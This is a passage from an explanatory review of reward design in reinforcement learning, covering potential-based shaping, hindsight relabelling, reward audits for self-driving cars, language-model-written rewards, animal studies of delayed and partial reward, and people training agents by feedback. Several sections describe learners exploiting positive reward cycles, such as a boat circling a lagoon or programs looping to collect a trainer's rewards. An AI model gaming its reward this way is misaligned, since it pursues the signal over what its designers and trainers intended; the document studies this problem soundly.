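### Intermediate rewards that preserve the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that cannot create such a loop. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the situation is. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the learner receives the usual reward plus

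$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential works like height on a hill. A walker gains height by climbing and loses it by descending, so a walker who returns to the starting point has gained nothing overall.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1})-\Phi(S_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(S_T)-\Phi(S_0)$$

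The potential of each situation between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs and the same power of $\gamma$, so these terms cancel. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(S_0)$. The same holds for an episode that never ends if the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, because $\gamma^T$ then shrinks to 0. Since the total depends only on where the learner started, every policy's value in a situation $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the policy that was best before is still best.

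In the corridor, suppose the potential is 0.1 times the cell's number, and 0 outside the exit. At a discount factor of 0.99, a step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.098, and the step back earns −0.101. Leaving cell 5 earns 1 at the exit but loses that cell's potential of 0.5. The table compares four designs at this discount factor for a learner that starts in cell 1.

| Added reward | Right and left forever | Straight to the exit |
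|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 for each step right | 5.03 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 for right, −0.1 for left | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Change in potential | −0.10 | 0.86 |

The change in potential lowers both returns by 0.1, the potential of cell 1, so the gap between them stays at 0.96. The simple penalty for steps to the left also removes the incentive to stay, although it does not have the form that Ng and colleagues describe.

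Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than their form, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some task. A designer who knows the task may still use another form safely, as with the reward for aligning crystals. Its divisor grows with every step, so the reward for turning the crystal towards the target is slightly larger than the penalty for then turning it back. But if all the turns are the same size, the total from going back and forth can't exceed the reward for the first turn.

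The theorem concerns only the best policy. How quickly a learner finds that policy depends on the potential. If the potential equals the true value of each cell under the best policy, the learner can tell good moves from bad ones immediately. At a discount factor of 0.9, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while a step back to cell 2 earns −0.15. This removes the delay in feedback, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. If the potential instead falls from left to right, early rewards encourage the learner to move away from the exit. The theorem still holds, but training could take longer than with no added reward.

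Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains this by showing that a potential acts as a first guess. Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose one learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives the added rewards. A second learner receives only the original rewards but starts with an estimate of $\Phi(s)$ for every action in situation $s$. After the same move, the first learner's error is

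$$r+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the original reward. The second learner's estimates are higher by $\Phi(s')$ and $\Phi(s)$, so its error comes to the same sum. Both learners therefore make the same updates throughout training. If their choices depend only on how the estimates for different actions compare, they also behave identically. A good potential gives the learner a head start, and a bad one gives it wrong estimates that it has to correct through experience.

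Distance to the goal is an obvious choice of potential, but often a poor one. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Keeping Your Distance* that simple distance-based rewards can trap a learner in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. If a wall separates a robot from its target and the gap is off to one side, the robot has to move away from the target before it can reach it. Going round the wall is still the best policy under a distance-based potential, but a robot that explores little may stay pressed against the wall because each small move away lowers its immediate reward.

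### Learning from failed attempts and from one example of success

Some methods deal with rare rewards without requiring the designer to define progress. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) relabels failed attempts as successes at another goal. The policy receives the goal as part of its input, so one policy can serve many goals. If a robot should push a box to point A but leaves it at point B, the algorithm stores the attempt twice, as a failure to reach A and as a success at reaching B. Learning to push the box to B helps the robot push it to A later.

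The simplest test of relabelling used a row of $n$ switches. The learner saw a target pattern, flipped one switch at a time, and received −1 for every step until the pattern matched. A standard algorithm learned the task for only up to 13 switches, but with relabelling it learned the task for up to 50, which have about a quadrillion possible patterns. A simulated robot arm trained with relabelling also learned to push, slide and pick up objects when it received only a signal for success or failure. The arm's learning algorithm failed at all three tasks without relabelling.

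The researchers then replaced the success signal with rewards based on the object's distance from the goal. Neither version of the algorithm learned any of the three tasks. The researchers suggested that the learner was increasing a quantity that differed from success, and that the penalty for moving an object the wrong way may have discouraged it from touching the object at all. Intermediate rewards can thus prevent a learner from reaching the performance it achieves with a sparse reward, whereas in the crystal experiment only the speed differed.

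Relabelling works when the learner knows what the goal is and lacks only the skill to reach it. It would not help with the 20 choices, because a learner that could produce any sequence on request would still not know which one earns the reward.

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm only one observation of the finished task, such as a block in the correct bin, and none of the actions that lead to it. Their algorithm learns which situations tend to follow which actions. It represents each pair of a situation and an action as one list of numbers and each possible later situation as another, and adjusts the two lists to match when the later situation did follow. The policy then favours actions whose lists match the goal's. The algorithm gives the policy the same difficult goal in every training attempt.

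Liu and colleagues expected this to work badly, because estimates for a goal that the learner has never reached should be meaningless. They tested it on three robot arm tasks and a spiral maze. A policy that moved at random had no successes in 600,000 attempts at each arm task and 400,000 attempts at the maze.

| Task | Attempts before the first success, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
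| Moving a block to a bin | 9,329 |
| Finding the way through a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Inserting a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

The arm first learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, all before its first success. The method outperformed both training on a range of easy and difficult goals that people had chosen and an algorithm with frequent, hand-designed rewards.

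*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial explanation. The algorithm in effect maximises rewards that it generates itself, based on how closely its representation of the present situation matches its representation of the goal. These rewards encourage the learner to explore until it reaches the goal, and then to repeat what worked. In the experiments, this effect came from describing situations with few numbers and did not require a neural network. The learner therefore still has intermediate rewards, but they change with its experience, and no designer has to choose them in advance.

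### How designers choose rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning practitioners had designed their most recent reward by the trial and error that Sutton and Barto describe. Designers usually keep the same learning algorithm throughout this process.

Booth and colleagues studied whether designers fit rewards too closely to a particular learning algorithm. They used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. In computer experiments, rewards that worked well with one learning algorithm, or one setting of its parameters, could do badly with another. Experts who designed rewards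 for the same task showed similar overfitting. These results weaken many published comparisons between frequent and sparse rewards. If researchers adjusted only the frequent reward to suit their algorithm, part of the gain in speed may disappear with a different algorithm.

The experts also tended to judge each situation separately, although training increases the sum of rewards over time. For example, a designer might give 1 per step for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. Each reward looks sensible on its own, but the sum can be higher for an agent that never eats. If a round trip to the food consists of 6 steps on the way there, 6 steps of eating and 8 steps of thirst, it earns 3 + 6 + 0 = 9. An agent that stays beside the water for the same 20 steps, hungry but not thirsty, earns 10.

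In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) apply eight checks for errors of this kind to reward functions from papers on self-driving cars at leading venues. One check compares a successful trip, a crash and staying parked. If a successful trip earns 10, a crash −20 and staying parked 0, driving has a positive expected return if fewer than one trip in three ends in a crash. To make driving worthwhile only when the car crashes less than once in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about a million.

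Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the rewards they examined. Where they could calculate the break-even crash rate, it was far higher than the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers. A designer may have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty small, since an untrained agent crashes often and a huge penalty could teach it never to drive. Because the audit covered the rewards as written, it does not show how often the trained cars crashed. An imperfect learner may drive more safely than its reward requires, in which case better training could make it more dangerous.

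### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over much of the trial and error. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the code for a simulated task and a description of the goal, and asked it to write reward functions as code. Their system trained an agent with each of 16 candidates and returned statistics on the results to GPT-4, which wrote new candidates based on the best one. The system repeated this for five rounds. Across 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent.

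Ma and colleagues compared the language model's rewards with the human ones on the same behaviour and found mostly weak correlations, especially on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet the language model's reward gave better results. Human designers may therefore have overlooked useful rewards because they started from their own idea of how to do the task.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method without the large search. On 13 of 17 tasks for simulated robot arms, agents trained with the generated rewards did about as well as, or better than, agents trained with expert-written rewards in both learning speed and success rate.

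A search like Eureka's still needs a separate measure of success to choose among candidate rewards. It can try many more rewards than a person can, but it tests them all with the same training algorithm, so it can overfit to that algorithm, as human designers do. The measure also has to be right. If the search had used the score in the boat-racing game, it would have selected rewards that taught the boat to circle in the lagoon.

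## Animal experiments on the timing and spacing of rewards

Psychologists were delaying and withholding animals' rewards decades before engineers wrote programs that learn from rewards. An experimenter can time a reward to within a fraction of a second, but can't choose the animal's learning rule and has to infer it from behaviour and brain recordings.

### Food that comes late

Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, gave hungry rats two levers. Each press of one lever produced a food pellet, and the other lever did nothing. The pellet came immediately for some rats and after 10 or 20 seconds for others. Over 14 sessions, all the rats with intact brains, eight at each delay, learned to favour the working lever. The delays slowed their learning and lowered the pressing rate they settled at.

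Rats could keep pressing while they waited, so the delay they experienced was often shorter than the one the experimenters had set. With a 10-second delay, for example, a rat that pressed twice, eight seconds apart, received its first pellet two seconds after the second press. The experimenters could have restarted the delay at every press, but this would have limited how often food could arrive. Even without restarts, rats that pressed less received less food, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of delay from that of reward frequency. In a further experiment, delays also increased pressing on the useless lever, as one would expect if rats sometimes credited the wrong action.

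Cardinal and Cheung cite earlier work in which rats learned to press a lever for food that came up to 32 seconds later, or up to 64 seconds later if they had already spent time in the chamber. That time may have taught them that food did not come without a press, leaving fewer rival explanations for the food. In other rats, Cardinal and Cheung damaged the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain. These rats learned normally when food was immediate but did worse than intact rats when it was delayed. Damage after training also impaired performance only when food was delayed, so the region seems to help rats both learn and keep up an action whose reward comes later.

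The delay gradient describes how a reward's influence on an earlier response falls with the time between them. Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, estimated it from rats facing a wall with 20 holes. Poking one hole produced water, but only once a set time had passed since the last water. For every poke, the researchers noted how long before the water it occurred and whether the rat repeated it before the next water. They fitted the curve

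$$\text{influence}=c\,e^{-kt}+b$$

where influence is the probability that the rat repeats the response and $t$ is the time in seconds from the response to the water. The constant $b$ is the probability for responses long before the water, $c$ is the extra influence of an immediate reward, and $k$ is the rate at which this extra influence fades. An eligibility trace fades in the same exponential way.

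For eight control rats, the average values were 0.53 for $c$, 0.12 for $b$ and 0.95 for $k$. These values give a rat a 65 per cent chance of repeating a poke made just before the water, a 32 per cent chance for one made a second earlier, and about a 12 per cent chance for one made five seconds earlier. Pooling the rats' data instead of fitting each rat separately gave a $k$ of 0.38, so the extra influence halves every 1.8 seconds instead of every 0.7. In a strain of rats that researchers use as a model of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the extra influence faded about four times as fast as in the control rats.

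These times are short compared with the 32 seconds over which rats can learn. Johansen and colleagues point to the many competing responses that a wall with 20 holes allows as a possible reason. Their method also tends to make the gradient look steep, because rats usually poked the water hole just before receiving water and would probably have returned to it anyway. The gradient was flatter when they left that hole out. The rate of fading therefore depends on the task as well as the animal.

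A signal can help an animal learn from a late reward. If a click immediately follows the right action and food reliably follows the click, the click itself becomes rewarding, and the animal no longer has to connect its action with the later food. Animal trainers use clickers for this reason. In 1948 the psychologist G. Robert Grice reported that when food came five seconds late, rats choosing between black and white paths learned much faster if they ate it in a box of the same colour as the correct path. In temporal-difference learning, the estimated value of a situation on the way to a reward plays the same role as the signal. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* discusses the hypothesis that the brain bridges the delay by releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger, in response to the signal, and that without this release a delay of even a few seconds would weaken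 the reward.

### Rewards for only some responses

In continuous reinforcement, every correct response earns a reward, while in partial reinforcement only some do. Partial reinforcement can depend on the number of responses (a ratio schedule) or on time (an interval schedule), and either kind of schedule can be fixed or variable. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described the resulting patterns of behaviour in detail in 1957.

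| Schedule | Example of what earns food | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | every tenth press | fast pressing, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | one press in ten on average, unpredictably | fast, steady pressing with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | the first press at least a minute after the last food | a pause, then faster and faster pressing |
| Variable interval | the first press after a wait that averages a minute | steady pressing at a moderate rate |

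On a ratio schedule, an animal that presses twice as fast earns twice as much food. On an interval schedule, pressing faster earns hardly any more, and if the interval is fixed, presses soon after a reward earn nothing. Two schedules that deliver the same amount of food can therefore produce very different behaviour. Rewards on a ratio schedule are both infrequent and, for some presses, delayed. Cardinal and Cheung point out that food immediately follows the last press but comes well after the earlier presses that helped to earn it.

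Animals usually keep responding for longer after rewards stop if they were rewarded only some of the time. This is the partial reinforcement extinction effect, which researchers have studied since the 1940s, according to *Affective–associative two-process theory*. A simple value estimate predicts the opposite. Suppose a learner expects 1 from a response that always earned a reward of 1, or 0.1 from one that earned it a tenth of the time, and gives up when its estimate falls below 0.05. With a step size of 0.1, it makes 29 unrewarded responses before giving up in the first case and 7 in the second.

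One explanation is that animals give up after missing a certain number of expected rewards. An animal used to a reward for every press misses ten rewards in ten presses, while an animal used to one reward in ten needs about 100 presses to miss as many. Another explanation, which *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* favours, is that partial reinforcement makes it harder to notice that rewards have stopped. One failure is unusual if every press has earned food, but if one press in ten earned it at random, 20 presses in a row have a 12 per cent chance of all failing by luck. Redish and colleagues built a reinforcement learning agent that used the time since its last reward to judge whether its situation had changed, and it also persisted for longer after partial reinforcement.

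Abram Amsel's frustration theory emphasises emotion instead. As *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* describes it, an animal becomes frustrated when it expects a reward and doesn't get one. Under partial reinforcement, the animal learns to carry on despite expecting this frustration, so it is less likely to stop when the rewards end.

The extra persistence seen after partial reinforcement may depend more on the rate of reward over time than on the share of trials rewarded. A 12-second sound that leads to food half the time gives the same rate of reward as a 24-second sound that always does. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (2025) matched rates of reward in two experiments with mice and found no extra persistence after partial reinforcement, which supports the idea that animals respond to the number of missing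 rewards. An earlier study with matched rates concluded that the effect remained, but before rewards stopped, its mice already responded more to the sound that always led to food, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Both studies used sounds that predicted food, so their findings may not apply to actions such as pressing a lever.

In an experiment Skinner reported in 1948, pigeons received food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and six of the eight birds developed rituals. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between deliveries, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner proposed that food happened to arrive just after some movement and strengthened it. The bird then repeated the movement, so it was more likely to be making it when food next arrived. In this account, the rituals result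 from faulty credit assignment.

Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded the pigeons' behaviour throughout each interval. Activities such as turning occurred mainly when food was not due soon. As the time for food approached, most birds pecked. If chance pairings had shaped the behaviour just before food, different birds should have developed different habits. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the expectation of food brings out pecking, which is how pigeons normally feed. The birds' rituals are therefore weak evidence that a reward strengthens whatever precedes it.

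### A tenth of the rewards in the same time

Most experiments on delay or partial reinforcement change several things at once. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) kept the delay constant and varied the spacing of rewards. They played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and gave them a drop of sugar water about a second later. The gap between a reward and the next tone averaged 60 seconds for 19 mice and 600 seconds for another 19. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, which allowed 50 pairings of tone and sugar water with the short gap and 6 with the long one. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned once it began to lick between the tone and the sugar water.

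Mice with the 60-second gap needed 94 pairings on average, and mice with the 600-second gap needed 8.8. Smaller groups trained with other gaps.

| Gap between pairings | Pairings needed | Gap × pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards came 30 to 600 seconds apart, the amount a mouse learned from each one rose in proportion to the gap. Mice needed about an hour and a half of training whatever the gap, so giving them ten times as many rewards in that time did not make them learn sooner. Mice with 60-second and 600-second gaps also ended up licking at about the same rate. Burke and colleagues found the same pattern with electric shocks. Mice given shocks three times as far apart learned to freeze after a third as many.

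The proportional rule did not hold at 3,600 seconds. It predicted learning after 1.3 pairings, but the five mice in this group needed 3.6, and their total training time more than doubled. A *Publisher Correction* in August 2026 realigned some misplaced plots of one mouse's licks in a figure about this group, but did not affect the averages.

Widely spaced rewards might help for other reasons, such as thirst, rest or novelty, so Burke and colleagues trained four more groups. The table shows how fast each group licked after the tone at the end of 40 pairings. The rate was 1.1 licks per second with the original 60-second gap and 3.7 with the original 600-second gap.

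| Change to the training | Licks per second |
|---|---|
| 60-second gap, but only six pairings a day | 0.9 |
| The same, plus about 55 minutes a day in the apparatus after the last pairing | 1.7 |
| 600-second gap, with other tones about once a minute | 5.0 |
| 600-second gap, with two servings of chocolate milk between pairings | 4.0 |

The first two groups learned slowly, so neither a small number of daily rewards nor extra time in the apparatus explains the difference. Frequent tones without rewards did not slow learning. The chocolate milk had a small effect. Mice given it needed 12 pairings, when the predicted number was 27 if milk and sugar water counted as the same reward and 8.5 if the milk made no difference. Mice therefore seem to track different rewards largely separately.

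In these experiments, longer gaps between rewards also meant longer gaps between tones. To separate the two, Burke and colleagues played the tone every 60 seconds to another group but followed it with sugar water only half the time. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number, and 87 tones, about the usual number, so leaving out half the rewards had not delayed learning. However, two of the ten mice never learned to lick at the tone, and the others ended up licking less than half as much as mice that always received sugar water. When only one tone in ten led to sugar water, mice began to lick after a median of 16 rewards, compared with 89 when every tone did.

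Under an older rule, the speed of learning depends on the average time between rewards divided by the length of the signal, not on either one alone. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (2025) traces this rule to findings from John Gibbon's laboratory in the late 1970s. Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, tested ratios from 1.5 to 300 in 14 groups of rats and also relate the number of trials needed to this ratio. Burke and colleagues never varied the delay between tone and sugar water, so their results with a reward after every tone fit either rule. Partial reinforcement can distinguish the two rules. Rewarding half the tones doubles both the time between rewards and the total signal time per reward, so the ratio stays the same, and under the older rule the mice should still have needed about 90 rewards.

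The experiment tested how mice learn to predict a reward, not how they learn to choose actions. The sugar water came whether or not the mice licked, so they did not have to learn which action earned it. Burke and colleagues suspect that repetition matters more for skills, where an animal may have to distinguish very similar sounds or refine its movements.

### What dopamine teaches

Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine is a teaching signal that carries the error of temporal-difference learning, which is the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it now has reason to expect. After some training, a tone that predicts sugar water triggers dopamine release. In Burke and colleagues' experiment, this response appeared after 36 pairings with the 60-second gap and after 3.6 with the 600-second gap, both times before the mice began to lick at the tone. The dopamine response,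 like the licking, therefore took a tenth as many pairings to appear when the gap was ten times as long.

Standard temporal-difference models do not predict this effect, because the designer sets the step size and nothing links it to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues explain their results with a model that Jeong and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, had proposed. In this model, an animal that receives a reward looks back and asks which cues came before it. It learns how often the cue $c$ precedes the reward $r$ and converts this into a forecast by Bayes' rule:

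$$p(r\mid c)=p(c\mid r)\,\frac{p(r)}{p(c)}$$

The animal can update the overall frequencies $p(r)$ and $p(c)$ continuously, but it can update $p(c\mid r)$ only when a reward arrives. For the formula to work in a changing world, all its terms must reflect the same past period. If rewards become ten times rarer, each reward must therefore change $p(c\mid r)$ ten times as much.

This model matched the constant training time better than standard temporal-difference learning did. Burke and colleagues also tried a temporal-difference model with its step size scaled to the time between rewards. It came much closer, but still needed more total training time when rewards were further apart. They consider the adjustment arbitrary because temporal-difference learning makes updates at every moment, not only at rewards. That objection matters for a theory of the brain, but an engineer could still use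 a larger step size for rare rewards if it worked. Most algorithms also count steps instead of seconds, so simply waiting longer between rewards would not help them learn.

Dopamine dips when an expected reward does not arrive, and the stage of training at which this dip first appears is further evidence against the standard models. Under the usual theory, the dip should appear at the same time as the dopamine response to the tone, or earlier, since both depend on expecting the reward. In mice that received sugar water after half the tones, the response to the tone appeared after 25 missing rewards and the dip only after 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a temporal-difference model could fit this result if it learned the timing of the reward later than the link between tone and reward.

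In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested another prediction of the backward-looking model. The best length of memory depends on how often events occur, because an animal that forgets quickly can't connect a reward with an early cue, while one that remembers for too long may connect unrelated events. The researchers therefore predicted that dopamine would rise steadily during a changing tone that led to a reward, but only if the gaps between trials were short. They observed the rise when the gaps averaged 8 seconds but not when they averaged 55 seconds.

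Other experiments favour temporal-difference learning. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice to expect water after an odour that led to it 75 per cent of the time. Some mice then received extra water without warning, and they began to lick less in response to the odour. Others received the same amount of extra water after a different odour, and their licking did not fall. Dopamine responses to the original odour fell in both groups, but much less in the second. The backward-looking model predicted similar responses in both groups with all of the roughly 21,000 combinations of settings the researchers tried.

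A temporal-difference model reproduced the difference once it included the mouse's expectations during the wait between trials. A mouse that may receive water at any moment already expects some before the odour, so the odour raises its expectation by less. Qian and colleagues published these results before Burke and colleagues' experiment, and studied responses after training, not the speed of learning. They acknowledge that temporal-difference models with fixed settings do not scale with time as the backward-looking model does, and suggest that more flexible settings might improve them. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) also supports the prediction-error account, but it examines the strength of trained animals' responses and leaves the number of trials animals need to learn to future work.

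## People who train machines by reward

When a person trains a machine by reward, engineers know the machine's learning rule but have to work out how the person gives rewards. This reverses the usual animal experiment, in which the researcher controls the rewards and studies how the animal learns. Researchers study human trainers by asking people, often paid online workers, to train programs in small simulated tasks. These experiments show what feedback people give after a few minutes' practice and how different algorithms respond to it, but professional trainers might behave differently.

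### Learning to predict the trainer

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches a program at work and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing one of two keys. The program receives no other reward. It learns to predict the person's feedback for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

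$$a=\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

Here $\hat H$ is the predicted feedback. After each press, the program corrects its prediction by a fraction of the error. In the original version, it changes nothing when the trainer doesn't press, because they may have stopped paying attention.

TAMER in effect uses a discount factor of 0. With only the exit reward, such a learner could never find its way along the corridor, because the first four moves earn nothing. Knox and Stone argue that the program doesn't need to look ahead when an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. Each press then works like a label in supervised learning. The program doesn't need random exploration either, as long as the trainer knows which actions are good. When the trainer punishes an action, the program's prediction for it falls until another action looks better, and the program tries that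 one. In Tetris and in a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, programs with human trainers reached a good policy in fewer attempts than programs learning alone.

People take time to react, so a press often refers to an action that is already over. TAMER divides each press among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. In later experiments, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. Under this assumption, a press of the reward key at 1.0 seconds refers to something that happened between 0.6 and 0.85 seconds, and a press at 1.1 seconds refers to something between 0.7 and 0.95 seconds.

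| Time of action (seconds) | Share of first press | Share of second press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The shares of credit from each press add up to 1. Actions next to the intended one also get some credit, but these errors average out if the neighboring actions vary from one occasion to the next. The method depends on a short delay within a known range, so it wouldn't work with a trainer who judged an action an hour later.

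### How far ahead the learner should look

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked whether a program would do better by maximising the sum of a trainer's future feedback, as reinforcement learning usually does with rewards. Nearly all earlier systems with human trainers had used discount factors between 0 and 0.9. The one apparent exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 per cent of its full value.

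The way people give feedback makes it risky for a program to look ahead. In records of 46 people who had trained TAMER programs, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them trained programs that couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris, yet still gave more reward than punishment. Such generous feedback can easily produce a positive reward cycle like the one in the corridor. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each move on a 19-move route to the goal, and the program finds a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per move. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal is worth about 17 and staying in the loop about 50.

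In the first of six experiments, Knox and Stone modeled the feedback of each of 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car, then had a program learn from each model with 15 different discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, the program failed to reach the goal within the 400-step limit with all 19 models, and at 0.99 it failed with 18. It generally collected more predicted feedback when it failed than when it reached the goal. However, these people had trained a program that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have given different feedback to one that also considered future feedback.

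The second experiment therefore used live training. Online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. Each trainer worked with one of five discount factors, and 42 trainers remained after exclusions. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robot reached the water. After training, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive cycle. Most trainers of the most far-sighted robots gave more punishment than reward. One trainer of a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key "worked".

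For the third experiment, Knox and Stone made the task continuing. Reaching the water now sent the robot back to the start without ending the episode, so it could keep receiving rewards. In the example above, repeating the 19-move route forever is worth 100, twice as much as the loop. With 107 trainers, success was about equally common at all discount factors below 1.

Far-sighted robots, which had high discount factors, also learned something about the goal itself. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the task and started them from each of ten cells off the best route. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of these 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 robots at 0.9 and none at lower discount factors. Trainers may have given the far-sighted robots more practice in cells off the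 best route, which would explain part of the advantage.

The remaining experiments showed that a continuing task isn't always enough. In the small maze, the robot could recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per move, which is impossible in large tasks. The fourth experiment used a robot that mostly updated cells near its current position. It needed 272 moves on average to find the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the original robot. Positive feedback had raised its estimates for the cells it had visited, while the estimates for all the others were still at their starting value of 0, so it tended to stay in familiar places. The fifth experiment returned to the hill-climbing car. Making the task continuing improved performance at discount factors of 0.3 and above, but results still got worse above 0.7.

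The sixth experiment added a pit near the start of the maze, and falling in counted as failure. When either the pit or the water ended the episode, the robot that planned thoroughly did worse than the one that planned mainly for nearby cells. Knox and Stone suspect that the thorough planner was more likely to find the loops. They advise designers of practical systems to have the learner consider only immediate feedback.

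### Incentives or messages

People may create these loops because they do not think of their feedback as something for the learner to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether trainers use rewards as incentives or as messages about which actions are right. A trainer offering incentives should avoid positive cycles, or remove them once the learner exploits them, but the cycles are harmless if the trainer is sending messages.

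A learner that treats feedback as messages tries to infer the policy $\pi^*$ that the trainer has in mind. From a history $h$ of situations $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and feedback $f_i$, it calculates

$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is how plausible the policy was before any feedback. The others are how likely each piece of feedback would be if the trainer wanted that policy. Suppose a trainer in the corridor rewards correct moves 90 per cent of the time and wrong moves 10 per cent of the time. If left and right seemed equally plausible at first, one reward for moving right raises the probability that right is correct to 90 per cent, and a second raises it to about 99 per cent. The learner has no reason to go back and collect more rewards.

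Trainers had to teach a virtual dog to walk home across a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and had to go up twice and right twice, avoiding a garden of four tiles. Trainers could give anything from a mild electric shock, scored as −1, to treats, scored as 1. If every correct move earns 1 and every wrong one −1, the dog can walk most of the path, cut back through the garden to the start and gain 2 on each loop.

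| Experiment | Trainers | What they trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 dogs, one move each | 36 trainers created a positive cycle |
| 1b | 80 | the same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 71 trainers created a positive cycle |
| 2a | 37 | one dog, programmed to improve over eight days | the garden loop earned 0.67 on the last day |
| 2b | 41 | one dog, with seven perfect days | the garden loop then earned 0.19, not reliably above 0 |
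| 3a–c | 540 | programs that learned from the feedback | trainers taught the full task reliably only to programs that inferred the policy |

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues also asked trainers whether a dog would accept certain punishments in return for certain rewards. They used the answers to identify loops that the trainer would expect a dog to like. Feedback from 15 of the 39 trainers closely matched the message account, but another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. These trainers may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go home.

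The third set of experiments showed trainers the consequences of their feedback. Each person had ten short game days to train one of six programs. Two programs inferred the trainer's intended policy, and four maximised reward. The learner appeared as a dog in two of the experiments and as a four-year-old boy in the other. In simulations, a teacher who offered well-designed incentives could teach all six programs the task in the time available. Human trainers taught all six to stay on the path, but often failed to get the reward-maximising programs home. Those programs stayed on the path and collected rewards instead. Programs that planned ahead maximised reward better than those that learned by trial and error, and were harder to train.

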